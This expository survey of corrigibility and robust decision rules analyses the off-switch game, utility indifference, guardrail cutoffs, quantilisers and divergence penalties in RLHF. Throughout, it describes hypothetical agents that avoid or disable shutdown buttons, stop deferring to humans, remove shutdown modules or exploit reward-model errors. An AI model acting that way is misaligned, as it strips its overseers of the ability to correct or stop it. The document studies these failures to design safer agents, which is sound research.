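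Even with an exact correction, the agent has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose it writes software for heavy machinery, and including code that stops the machinery on command would lower N by 0.001. The agent leaves the code out, however much damage the machinery would do after a press, because the correction compensates the agent for that damage. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives two examples that differ only in whether avoiding the button brings the system a trivial loss or a trivial gain. The human can shut down a faulty system in the first example, but the system always avoids the button in the second.

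The correction can also make the value an agent assigns to an action discontinuous in its beliefs. In an example from Soares and colleagues, N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and the agent can build a small arm that presses the button after tails. With the arm, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so expected N given no press is 10. Watching a fair coin without building the arm is worth 5. If the agent gives heads a probability of one in a billion, watching is worth almost nothing, but the arm is still worth 10. If that probability is zero, a press is certain and the arm's value is undefined. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve this problem.

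Later designs try to avoid the exact balance. *Absolutist AI* (2023) proposes an agent that prefers an unpressed button but has a duty not to interfere with it and a duty to comply. The designers have to write those duties without loopholes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for utilities under which no amount of one good makes up for the loss of another. Such an agent might refuse to trade away its off switch for any amount of another good, but these preferences are discontinuous, as with the aquarium and the park earlier.

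Soares and colleagues listed five requirements for an agent that accepts shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no agent maximising a single discounted reward can meet all five across a class of problems that includes tampering with the reward. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a change designers can make to any goal. The change meets four of the requirements directly, and an extension addresses the remaining requirement that any new agents the system creates must also obey shutdown commands.

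### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) relies on uncertainty instead of indifference. The agent's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it does not know whether a certain action would be good or bad. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. If the human always decides correctly, a proposed action goes ahead only if it is good, so proposing is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the agent assigns any positive probability, however small, to the action being good and to its being bad.

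The size of these probabilities starts to matter once the human can make mistakes. Suppose the action is worth either 10 or −10, the agent gives probability h to harm, and the human decides wrongly with probability e. Acting at once is worth 10(1 − 2h). If the agent defers, a good action goes ahead with probability (1 − h)(1 − e) and a bad one with probability he, so deferring is worth 10(1 − h − e). The difference is 10(h − e), and the agent defers only if h is above e. With e = 2%:

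| Agent's probability of harm | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Choice | Chance that harm occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | 9.58 | 9.59 | defer | 0.042% |
| 1.9% | 9.62 | 9.61 | act | 1.9% |

The expected payoff hardly changes, but the chance of harm rises 45-fold. The choice flips at h = e because below that point an order to stop no longer changes the agent's decision. At h = 2.1%, the order would raise the probability the agent assigns to harm to 51.2%, so it would prefer to stop. At h = 1.9%, the order would raise that probability to only 48.7%, so the agent would prefer to go ahead.

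Overriding a human is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) concludes from their results that a useful agent needs a "fine balance" in its uncertainty, and several ordinary changes can upset it:

- The agent learns more. If it starts at h = 50%, two observations that each favour "good" by 10 to 1 bring h below 1%, and it stops deferring.
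- Asking costs something. If it costs 0.5, the agent defers only when h is above 7%. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also examines how the cost of a message changes the best strategy.
- The agent finds a better source of information. With a test that errs 1% of the time, disabling the switch and following the test is worth 0.1 more than deferring, whatever h is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their model.
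- The agent sees everything the human sees. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that it then has no incentive to defer. Simple remedies, such as giving the human more information or the agent less, can backfire.

Higher stakes make the agent defer to the human at lower values of h. If a bad action loses 1,000 instead of 10, the agent keeps deferring until h falls to about 0.02%.

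### Errors in the agent's model of human goals

The off-switch game belongs to a framework called *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), in which an agent learns a human's goals from the human's behavior. Carey asks what happens if the agent's model of human goals contains a programming error.

In Carey's example, a hidden parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. A safe action earns the human 1, and a risky one earns 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a sign error has turned the formula into 2 + 52θ. A system with the error expects the risky action to earn 2 or 54, so it chooses that action whatever the human recommends and whatever it learns about θ. The human loses 50 in the 5% of cases where the error is present and θ is 1, which contributes −2.5 to the human's expected reward and outweighs the most the human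 could gain in the other cases. A shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty system assigns shutting down a value of 0.

The off-switch game theorem does not apply here because it assumes that the agent has correct beliefs about the human's reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left errors in those beliefs to future work.

A sign error is a large error, though. If the programmer had typed 51 instead of 52, the system would still follow the human's advice. The expected damage also changes continuously with the probability q of the sign error. With the best advice, the human's expected reward is 1.5 − 25.5q, which is −1.05 at q = 10% but 1.25 at q = 1%. Carey's example therefore shows that deference can fail completely in a system with the wrong kind of error, but not that arbitrarily small errors cause large losses.

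Carey adds that an erroneous prior can cause the same problems. In the example with payoffs of 10 and −10, an agent with h = 0 will ignore any number of orders to stop. If h is one in a million and the agent believes that the human's errors are independent, it will obey after four orders, because each order multiplies the odds of harm by 49. Deference therefore weakens gradually as h falls towards zero, but at zero the human can no longer correct the agent.

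One proposed safeguard makes the agent follow human advice for a trial period and then check how well its model predicted that advice. If the predictions were poor, the agent defers from then on. Carey describes a system that would pass this check even though it cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one, because its code gives both the same label. It predicts the label perfectly during the trial, then always takes the bad action. If the good action is shutting down, the system ignores every shutdown order after the trial.

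*The Veto Variable* (2026) reports a different reply, from Paul Christiano. He argues that training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown will plausibly select for deference as a stable attractor, so small errors would tend to correct themselves. This is an empirical claim about training, and the theorems discussed here neither support nor refute it.

Carey recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify, and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. In Carey's example, hard-coding shutdown raises the human's best expected reward to at least 0.9, as long as the system cannot avoid the states where the button works. In the example with payoffs of 10 and −10, unconditional deference would lose at most 0.2 per decision. But an agent certain that its action is good would give up as much as 0.2 to remove the module, so the designers also have to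 give removal a large downside or make it pointless.

### Planning for every plausible hypothesis

A cautious agent can also protect itself against mistaken beliefs by planning for the worst of several hypotheses. It has to leave out the least plausible ones, or it could hardly ever act.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and selects them in order, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. It follows the plan with the highest worst-case value across those models. It hands control to a mentor if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, and also at random times when the mentor seems likely to do better.

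The theorem concerns any event E that has not happened yet, such as a disaster nobody has thought to describe. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take a model that matches the true environment until E happens, and then gives zero reward forever. If E is simple enough to detect, this model is among the agent's hypotheses.
2. Until E happens, the model and the truth make identical predictions, so the ratio c of their weights never changes.
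3. While the model is in the agent's set, any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore chooses another plan or hands over to the mentor.
4. The model must be in the set whenever its weight is above 1 − β.

The probability that the agent is never the first to cause E is therefore at least

1 − (1 − β)/(cw),

where w is the prior weight of the true environment. With β = 99.99%, c = 0.1 and w = 1%, this is 90%. If w is 0.1%, the bound is zero.

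Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could choose all the actions for an initial period to raise the weight of the truth before the agent takes over. Raising w to 10% would raise the bound to 99%. But experience cannot raise c as long as E has not happened. If prior weight halves with each extra bit of description, an event that takes 20 bits to specify has a c of about one in a million. The theorem then guarantees nothing unless β is above 99.9999%.

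The 2024 guardrail of Bengio and colleagues uses a different cutoff. It shortlists a theory if the theory's posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all more probable ones, then acts on the most pessimistic theory on the shortlist.

The two cutoffs can keep very different sets of theories. Suppose one theory has half the weight and a hundred others have 0.5% each. With α = 10%, the guardrail drops all hundred, although together they hold half the weight. With β = 90%, Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps 81 of them, because β limits the total weight the agent can ignore.

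### A catastrophe theory at the cutoff

Suppose only two theories remain. One gives an action a 0.1% probability of causing harm, and the other gives it a 100% probability. The guardrail rejects actions with an estimated risk above 5%, and α is 10%.

| Weight of the catastrophe theory | Average estimate of harm | Highest estimate on the shortlist | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1% | 10.2% | 100% | reject |
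| 9.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | allow |

When the catastrophe theory's weight falls by 0.2 percentage points, the guardrail's estimate falls from 100% to 0.1%. The guardrail then allows an action with an average risk of 10%, twice the limit. A guardrail that averaged over the theories would have rejected the action both times. Cohen and Hutter's agent with β = 90% would also drop the catastrophe theory between the two rows.

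The outcome can also depend on how designers list the theories. If they split the catastrophe theory at 10.1% into two variants of 5.05% each, the guardrail drops both and allows the action. Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps one variant, because the rival theory covers only 89.9% of the probability. The α-cut rule avoids such jumps when its credal set is convex, but these agents apply their cutoffs to individual theories, without mixtures of them.

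The guardrail's theorem remains true throughout, but the estimate it uses to bound the true risk is discontinuous in the posterior. A cutoff as high as 10% also gives little assurance. Even if the true theory has a prior weight of 50%, the theorem guarantees only an 80% chance that the estimates never fall below the true risk.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound without a cutoff. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds

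(largest value of posterior weight × estimated harm, over all theories) / (δ × prior weight of the truth).

This bound is continuous in the posterior but usually too weak to be useful. With δ = 5% and a prior weight of 10% on the truth, the catastrophe theory gives a bound of about 2,000% in both rows of the table. The safe theory alone would give about 18%, so the guardrail would reject the action even if the catastrophe theory predicted no harm.

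### When the true theory has too little weight

The proof of the shortlist theorem uses the fact that, when the true theory generates the data, 1 divided by its posterior weight does not increase on average. The chance that its posterior weight ever falls below δ times its prior weight is therefore at most δ. If α is below δ times the prior weight, the true theory stays on the shortlist with probability at least 1 − δ.

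Bengio and colleagues show that this limit is essentially exact. Suppose the true theory has a prior weight of 1% and gives the first observation a probability of 1%, while its only rival gives that observation a probability of 100%. The true theory's weight then falls to about 0.01%. If the theories agree about all later observations and differ only about harm, that weight never recovers, so a guardrail with α = 0.02% permanently excludes the true theory.

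This could happen with theories about harm. Suppose the "harm theory" says that a warning light comes on when harm has occurred, and the "sensor theory" says that it comes on only when a sensor has recorded harm. As long as the sensor works, the two theories make the same predictions, so their odds stay at the prior odds. If those odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the sensor theory and the data rule out every other theory, a guardrail with α = 1% will eventually drop the harm theory. If the sensor then fails, the data favour the sensor theory even more. With α below about 0.1%, both theories stay on the shortlist until the first failure. In that case, the guardrail can prevent tampering with the sensor if the harm theory counts tampering as harm.

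If the agent gives the true theory no weight, the guardrail may never settle. In another of their examples, a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two biased coins, say one that lands heads 60% of the time and one that lands heads 40% of the time. Six more heads than tails is enough to push the 40% theory below a 10% cutoff, and six more tails than heads does the same to the 60% theory. The lead switches between heads and tails infinitely often, so if only one theory predicts harm, the guardrail alternates forever between allowing and rejecting the same action.

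*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) needs no condition on prior weight because it does not use a Bayesian posterior. Its agent asks a mentor for help, and its guarantee holds in every environment that satisfies the paper's assumptions. Designers have to check those assumptions instead of the prior.

### Replacing the worst case with an average

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent averages over all its models instead of applying a cutoff to hypotheses. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the models allow for a reward as low as −L. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it has little to gain from anything unfamiliar and, by its models, could lose an enormous amount.

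Suppose L is 999 and every available plan has a probability q of earning −999 per step from now on, and otherwise earns 1 per step. Each plan's value is then 1 − 1,000q, so a fall in q from 10.1% to 9.9% raises it only from −100 to −98. The mentor takes over whenever the value is −1 or lower, so control still switches abruptly, but at q = 0.2%. By the agent's own estimate, the risk therefore jumps by only about 0.2 percentage points at the switch. Raising L to 9,999 lowers the switching point to 0.02%, but makes most terms in the bound on the agent's performance at least 100 times larger. Ebtekar and Cohen also say that their safety bound, unlike Cohen and Hutter's, does not depend on the environment's complexity.

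The 2026 predictor of Bengio and colleagues also approximates a single posterior, so its estimate in the example with two theories would change only from 10.2% to 10.0%. Its guardrail compares the predicted log-odds of harm from an action with those from doing nothing, and blocks the action if the difference exceeds a threshold. But the guarantee concerns danger as estimated from the posterior, so it does not cover cases where the posterior gives the true theory too little weight.

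### Gradual failure, sudden failure and safety margins

A small violation of a theorem's condition can make some quantities change gradually while others jump:

| Design | Small violation | What changes gradually | What can change at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | The correction is slightly wrong | The price the agent would pay to influence the button | Whether it interferes, if interfering is free |
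| Off-switch game | The agent's doubt falls below the human's error rate | The expected payoff | Whether it defers |
| Plausibility cutoff | The true theory has less prior weight | The guaranteed probability of safety, down to zero | The estimate of harm, when a theory leaves the set |

Defenders of these designs can answer that engineers rarely need exact conditions because they can add a margin. If every way of influencing the button lowers the agent's expected utility by at least 1, an error of less than 1 in the correction is harmless. In the off-switch example, an agent that overrides the human only for an expected gain of more than 0.2 never does so. With α = 0.01%, a catastrophe theory leaves the two-theory shortlist when the agent gives it a weight of about 0.01%, so dropping it adds only about 0.01% to the risk by the agent's own estimate. An accident limit of 1% would leave ample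 room for that increase.

Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that a large margin need not make an agent useless. They expect a 99% pessimistic agent to exploit roughly the patterns it can be 99% sure are real, and they think people overlook many such patterns.

The experiments of Bengio and colleagues suggest that the margin can leave an agent with little reward. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and an episode ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. With intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged over the theories, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so the theorem gave no guarantee for α above about 0.1%, and the guardrail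 performed moderately well only above that level.

Margins also have to account for risk adding up over repeated actions. Even with a guardrail based on the true theory, there were many explosions when it allowed actions with a risk of up to 10%, since 25 actions with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

A margin that covers typical errors may also be too small if the agent searches for actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates. The 2024 paper lists this as an open problem. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues respond by never rewarding the predictor for the consequences of its predictions, so that training does not directly encourage loopholes. They argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which is unlikely by accident. The argument does not cover disasters that a single wrong estimate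 could cause, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

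## Smoothing and regularising the choice

A safety margin keeps an agent away from a jump but does not remove it. Only deterministic rules have to jump, so an agent can avoid jumps by randomising, with probabilities that change gradually as its beliefs change. Another approach allows jumps but limits the harm that any of them can do.

### Entropy regularisation and the softmax policy

The *entropy* of a policy measures how random its choices are. If the policy picks action a with probability π(a), its entropy is

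H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a),

which is 0 for a definite choice and ln n for an even choice among n actions. Under *entropy regularisation*, the agent maximises its expected value plus τH, where the positive number τ is the *temperature*. If Q(a) is the value of action a, the best policy is the *softmax* policy

p(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(Q(b)/τ) over all actions b. To see why, rewrite Q(a) as τ ln p(a) + τ ln Z. For any policy π, the objective is then

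τ ln Z − τ × (Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from p).

The divergence is zero when π equals p and positive otherwise, so the softmax policy is the only optimum. Tied actions get equal probabilities, and a slight change in their values changes those probabilities only slightly.

At a temperature of 0.1, a softmax agent choosing between two actions whose values differ by 0.01 picks the better one 52.5% of the time. If the values differ by 1, the odds against the worse action are about 22,000 to 1, so the agent would take it about 45 times in a million decisions. The risk also grows with the number of bad actions. If there are 100,000 actions that are each worse than the best one by 1, the agent would pick one of them 82% of the time.

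In sequential problems, the softmax formula applies in every state, and action values include future entropy bonuses. *The Policy Cliff* proves that if no reward changes by more than ε, the policy in each state changes by at most

ε / (2τ(1 − γ))

in total variation distance. The proof combines two bounds. Action values change by at most ε/(1 − γ), as they do without the entropy bonus, and the softmax policy changes by at most 1/(2τ) times the largest change in action value.

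With τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the sensitivity constant is 500 (or 1,000 with the doubled distance), so a reward error of 0.001 could shift up to half of the policy's probability. A shift almost this large can happen when two actions lead to separate futures. If the error raises every reward in one future by 0.001 and lowers every reward in the other by the same amount, the gap between the two actions' values moves by 0.2. An agent that picked the first action 27% of the time could then pick it 73% of the time.

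A higher temperature makes the policy less sensitive but lowers its reward. The total loss is at most τ ln n/(1 − γ), the largest possible entropy bonus, because the agent could always have forgone the bonus and followed the best deterministic policy. The sensitivity constant is inversely proportional to τ, so changing τ to halve one bound doubles the other.

In the proceed-or-wait example, temperature also affects safety:

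| Temperature | Chance of proceeding at 98.9% confidence | Chance of proceeding at 99.1% confidence | Highest accident risk at any confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no randomising) | 0 | 100% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 73% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 47.5% | 52.5% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 49.8% | 50.2% | 3% |

Some randomness lowers the highest risk, because the deterministic agent is most dangerous at the cutoff, where the softmax agent proceeds only half the time. But too much randomness raises that risk. At a temperature of 10, an agent that is only 87% confident still proceeds 23% of the time. *The Policy Cliff* mentions a similar drawback for language models, which may give some probability to subtly flawed or fabricated answers if they earn nearly as much reward as good ones.

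### Regularisation as protection against reward errors

Researchers had long suspected that entropy regularisation makes policies robust. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that it does so for certain errors. In a one-step version of their result, an adversary may replace the reward r with any r′ for which the average of exp((r(a) − r′(a))/τ) over the n actions is at most 1. The lowest expected reward that a policy can then get is

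expected reward under r + τH − τ ln n.

The last term is the same for every policy, so the softmax policy is exactly the maximin policy for this set of rewards.

If two actions have rewards of 2 and 1 and the temperature is 1, the softmax policy takes the better action 73% of the time. Its worst-case reward is 1.62, reached when the adversary sets both rewards to 1.62. Always taking the action with reward 2 guarantees only 1.31.

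The protection is weak at low temperatures, because the adversary it guards against can lower an action's reward by at most τ ln n. For two actions at a temperature of 0.1, this limit is about 0.07. This fits Eysenbach and Levine's simulations, in which a robot arm pushed a puck that the researchers moved partway through. Only the agent trained with the largest entropy bonus coped with the bigger displacements.

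Eysenbach and Levine prove a weaker result for errors in transition probabilities. The agent has to train on a pessimistic reward, which includes the logarithm of the original reward and a bonus for reaching states where the next step is hard to predict. Its score then gives a lower bound on its worst-case performance, but only for an unusual set of errors. They warn that the agent may not be robust to the sets of errors that researchers normally use.

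*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) works in the other direction, deriving the matching penalty from a set of errors. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) extends this to agents that learn without a model. If the vector of reward errors in a state has length at most ρ, the worst case lowers the expected reward there by ρ times the length of the policy's probability vector. That length is 1 when the policy always picks the same action and 0.71 when it picks evenly between two, so this penalty also favours randomising.

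Their theorem can also reproduce the entropy bonus, but only with a set of errors that depends on the policy. At a temperature of 1, the adversary must raise the reward of each action by at least ln(1/π(a)). This set excludes the original reward unless the policy is deterministic, so it is hard to interpret as a list of mistakes a designer might make.

Derman and colleagues also show that protecting against errors in transition probabilities requires a further penalty that depends on the agent's value function. An ordinary entropy bonus leaves out this penalty, although transition errors can do more damage than reward errors over long horizons. The "twice regularised" method includes both penalties and saves computing time because the agent does not have to solve a worst-case problem at every step. But its convergence proof covers only small errors. With γ = 0.99 and 100 states, the vector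 of transition errors in each state must have a length below about 0.001.

### Smooth substitutes for maximin

Economists have smoothed the maximin rule itself. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, warn that an exclusive focus on bad outcomes can lead to extreme policies that perform poorly in normal conditions. Their *multiplier preferences* start from a single model P and let an imagined adversary replace it with any distribution Q, at a price. An action with utility u is worth

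min over Q of [expected utility under Q + θ × (divergence of Q from P)] = −θ ln E[exp(−u/θ)],

where the last expectation is under P. When θ is very large, the adversary can afford almost no change, and the value approaches ordinary expected utility. As θ goes to zero, changes become free, and the value approaches the utility in the worst state that P considers possible. This is the maximin rule for the set of all distributions over those states.

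The formula implies a guarantee that weakens gradually as the truth, Q, diverges from the model, P. The action's expected utility under Q is at least its multiplier value minus θ times the divergence of Q from P. The guarantee does not cover disasters that the model leaves out, because the divergence is then infinite.

If the agent may randomise, its choice also becomes continuous. In the proceed-or-wait example, an agent with confidence p in safety and θ = 100 proceeds with probability

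ln(p / (99(1 − p))),

or with probability 0 or 1 if this falls outside that range. The agent never proceeds below 99% confidence, unlike the softmax agent. It proceeds 11% of the time at 99.1%, 70% of the time at 99.5%, and always above about 99.6%. Its accident risk never exceeds 0.37% if its confidence is accurate. The price is that at 99.5% confidence it expects to gain only 0.35 instead of 0.5.

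*Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2014) reviews a related rule, which fixes a maximum divergence C and takes the worst case within it. An agent that is 99.5% confident must allow for an accident risk of about 0.85% if C is 0.001, but 1.8% if C is 0.01. If it doesn't randomise, it proceeds in the first case and waits in the second. *Some comments about James Watson's and Chris Holmes' "Approximate Models and Robust Decisions"* (2016) argues that C is hard to set because such neighbourhoods are so abstract. Few engineers could say which of these two values describes their model's accuracy.

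The *smooth ambiguity* model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed in 2005, applies to an agent with several models. It gives each model P a weight μ(P) and values an action at

φ⁻¹( Σ μ(P) φ(expected utility under P) ),

where φ is an increasing function that flattens out, so that bad models count for more than their weight. A common choice is φ(x) = −exp(−λx). As λ goes to zero, the value approaches the Bayesian average. As λ grows without limit, it approaches the lowest expected utility under any model with positive weight, which is the maximin rule again.

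The earlier catastrophe model shows what happens in between. The main model values proceeding at 0.9, and the catastrophe model, with a weight of 0.1%, values it at −99:

| λ | Value of proceeding | Weight on the catastrophe model above which the agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Bayesian) | 0.80 | 0.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | −30 | 0.0004% |
| 1 | −92 | 6 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| infinite (maximin) | −99 | 0 |

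For any finite λ, the value changes continuously as the new model's weight rises from zero. At λ = 1, however, the change is so steep that no one could distinguish the agent from a maximin agent.

### Quantilisers

All of these rules depend on the agent's estimates of utility. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule whose safety guarantee does not depend on them. MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015) summarises the work, which Taylor presented in 2016. A *quantiliser* starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as the actions a careful human might take. It ranks these actions by estimated utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to each action's probability under the trusted distribution.

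Let π₀(a) be the trusted probability of action a, and c(a) its expected harm, which is never negative. The bound on harm takes three steps:

1. The top fraction has a total trusted probability of q. Restricting the choice to it multiplies the probability of each action inside by 1/q and reduces the others to zero. An action on the boundary may get something in between.
2. Every action therefore has a probability of at most π₀(a)/q.
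3. Multiplying by c(a) and adding over all actions gives an expected harm of at most 1/q times the expected harm under π₀.

Estimated utility affects only the ranking, and the proof holds for any ranking. If actions drawn from the trusted distribution cause an accident once in 100,000 decisions, a quantiliser with q = 1% causes one at most once in 1,000, however wrong its utility estimates are. Taylor also shows that no rule with the same limit on harm can achieve a higher estimated utility.

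A quantiliser's policy is discontinuous in its beliefs. If 1,000 equally likely plans have almost the same estimated utility, a tiny change in belief can replace all ten plans in the top 1%. The total variation distance between the old and new policies is then 1, but the same harm bound applies to both.

The bound depends on the accuracy of the trusted distribution. If the distribution the agent samples from is off by δ in total variation, the probability of an accident can be higher by δ/q. With q = 1%, an error of 0.001 can add as much as 10 percentage points. The bound also weakens over repeated decisions. An agent that quantilises ten decisions separately with q = 10% can make a particular sequence of actions 10 billion times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. Quantilising whole plans avoids this, but it requires a trusted distribution over plans.

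*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also needs a limit on benefits that the agent's utility function leaves out. Suppose 99% of trusted actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 1% have a hidden harm of 99. These effects cancel on average, so the trusted distribution looks harmless, but a quantiliser with q = 1% might select only the harmful actions. Without a limit on hidden benefits, the guarantee holds only for an agent that imitates the trusted distribution.

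Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. Agents that maximised the reward exploited the flaws in all three and did worse than the quantilisers. But a quantiliser was substantially better than plain imitation on only one task, and somewhat worse on the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task that met the theorem's conditions. The quantilisers had to learn from a few hundred to a few thousand recorded games, so they only approximated the theorem's rule.

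### Why a penalty on divergence can fail

Developers of language models usually use a softer method to keep a model near a trusted policy. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they train a reward model on human judgements, then train the language model to maximise that reward minus a penalty proportional to its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. This penalty makes the optimal policy continuous in the reward, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a small divergence does not ensure a good outcome.

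The difficulty arises if the errors in the reward are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are more likely than under any exponential distribution. Suppose the original model's reward exceeds t with probability t⁻³ for every t above 1. A new policy raises the probability of a reward above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 10,000 and otherwise behaves as before. This has two effects:

- The expected reward rises by more than 100.
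- The divergence is about 10⁻⁴ × ln(10¹⁴), or 0.003.

With a higher threshold, the same gain requires even less divergence. If the probability of exceeding t were e⁻ᵗ instead, the change would require a divergence of about 100.

Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy has arbitrarily high expected reward and arbitrarily small divergence from the original model. If the extreme rewards come from errors rather than real quality, such a policy is no more useful than the original model. By the same calculation, a limit on divergence does not limit expected harm if harm is heavy-tailed under the trusted policy.

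They also prove that if the error and the true utility are light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty enough makes the optimal policy's true utility as high as we like. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice.

Replacing the penalty with a quantiliser does not fully solve the problem. Kwa and colleagues also consider choosing at random among all actions whose reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantiliser does. If the errors are independent of utility and have sufficiently heavier tails than utility, raising the threshold brings expected utility back to that of the trusted policy. A quantiliser with a very small q would therefore gain almost nothing over the trusted policy, and its limit on harm would also be weak.

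The reward models Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that would get an extreme score from the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. Producing their highest-scoring text 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13. The theorem therefore describes a risk for future reward models more than a known fault in these. Bounding the reward would prevent the problem.

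### Stricter measures of divergence

A different remedy is to penalise large increases in probability more heavily. The *chi-squared divergence* χ² uses the ratio of each action's new probability to its trusted one, and 1 + χ² is the average squared ratio under the trusted policy. As *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) shows,

expected harm ≤ √(1 + χ²) × √(average squared harm under the trusted policy).

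The same inequality applies to rewards. In the example above, 1 + χ² is about 10¹⁰, although the Kullback–Leibler divergence is only 0.003. Limiting χ² to 3 would keep the expected reward below 3.5.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies *Rényi divergences*, a family of measures with a parameter called the order. Order 1 gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, order 2 is equivalent to chi-squared, and infinite order depends only on the largest ratio. The paper proves that limiting any divergence of order above 1 also limits the gain in reward, if the tails fall at least as fast as exp(−tᵏ) for some positive k, up to scale. This covers many heavy tails but not power laws like the one above. The bound stays above zero even when the policy does not change, so it limits the gain without showing that small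 changes in policy have small effects.

Under a limit of order 2, the optimal policy gives each action a probability proportional to its trusted probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds a threshold. At higher orders, the size of the excess matters less. As the order goes to infinity, all that matters is whether the reward exceeds the threshold, and the agent becomes a quantiliser.

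Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on rewards they had made heavy-tailed, for example by raising scores to the eighth power. With the Kullback–Leibler penalty, training was unstable, and higher training rewards did not reliably mean higher scores from a stronger reward model. Higher orders gave smoother results, and they kept this advantage when the extreme rewards came from attacks on the reward model. Because another reward model did the scoring, it is unclear whether people would have preferred the answers.

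*Best-of-n* sampling draws n answers from the original model and keeps the one with the highest reward. This can make an answer at most n times as likely as before, so the method has the same harm bound as a quantiliser with q = 1/n. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses a version that picks among the n answers by softmax. When the reward model is wrong, the paper's bound on performance is best at an intermediate temperature, because a low temperature amplifies the reward model's errors and a high one makes too little use of its information.

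### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | What becomes continuous | Cost in performance | Guarantee it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded utility | Expected utility, as beliefs change | Treats very large stakes as nearly equal | A small error in belief has a small mismatch cost |
| α-cut rule | The updated credal set | Can discard the true model; some bets look worse in advance than later | Worst-case value stays stable after evidence |
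| Entropy regularisation | The probability of each action | Up to τ ln n per step | Small reward errors cause limited changes in behaviour |
| Multiplier preferences | The value of each action, and the choice if the agent can randomise | Passes up some good bets | A minimum expected utility that falls as the model's error grows |
| Smooth ambiguity | The value of each action, as the weights on models change | Passes up some good bets | Adding a model with a small enough weight has a small effect |
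| Kullback–Leibler penalty | The probability of each action | Keeps the agent near the trusted policy | Limits bounded harm, but not heavy-tailed harm |
| Chi-squared penalty | The probability of each action | Restricts rare, extreme actions more | Limits expected harm if the average squared harm is finite |
| Quantiliser | Nothing, as beliefs about utility change | Gives up the single best action | Expected harm at most 1/q times the trusted level |

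A designer can combine some of these repairs. Suppose the agent maximises expected value plus an entropy bonus, but may not make any action more than 1/q times as likely as the trusted distribution does. This problem has exactly one solution, which changes continuously with the estimated utilities by the maximum theorem. The quantiliser's harm bound still holds, since its proof used only the limit on probabilities. Compared with a plain quantiliser, the agent loses at most τ ln n in estimated utility per decision. It still depends as much as the quantiliser does on the quality of the trusted distribution.
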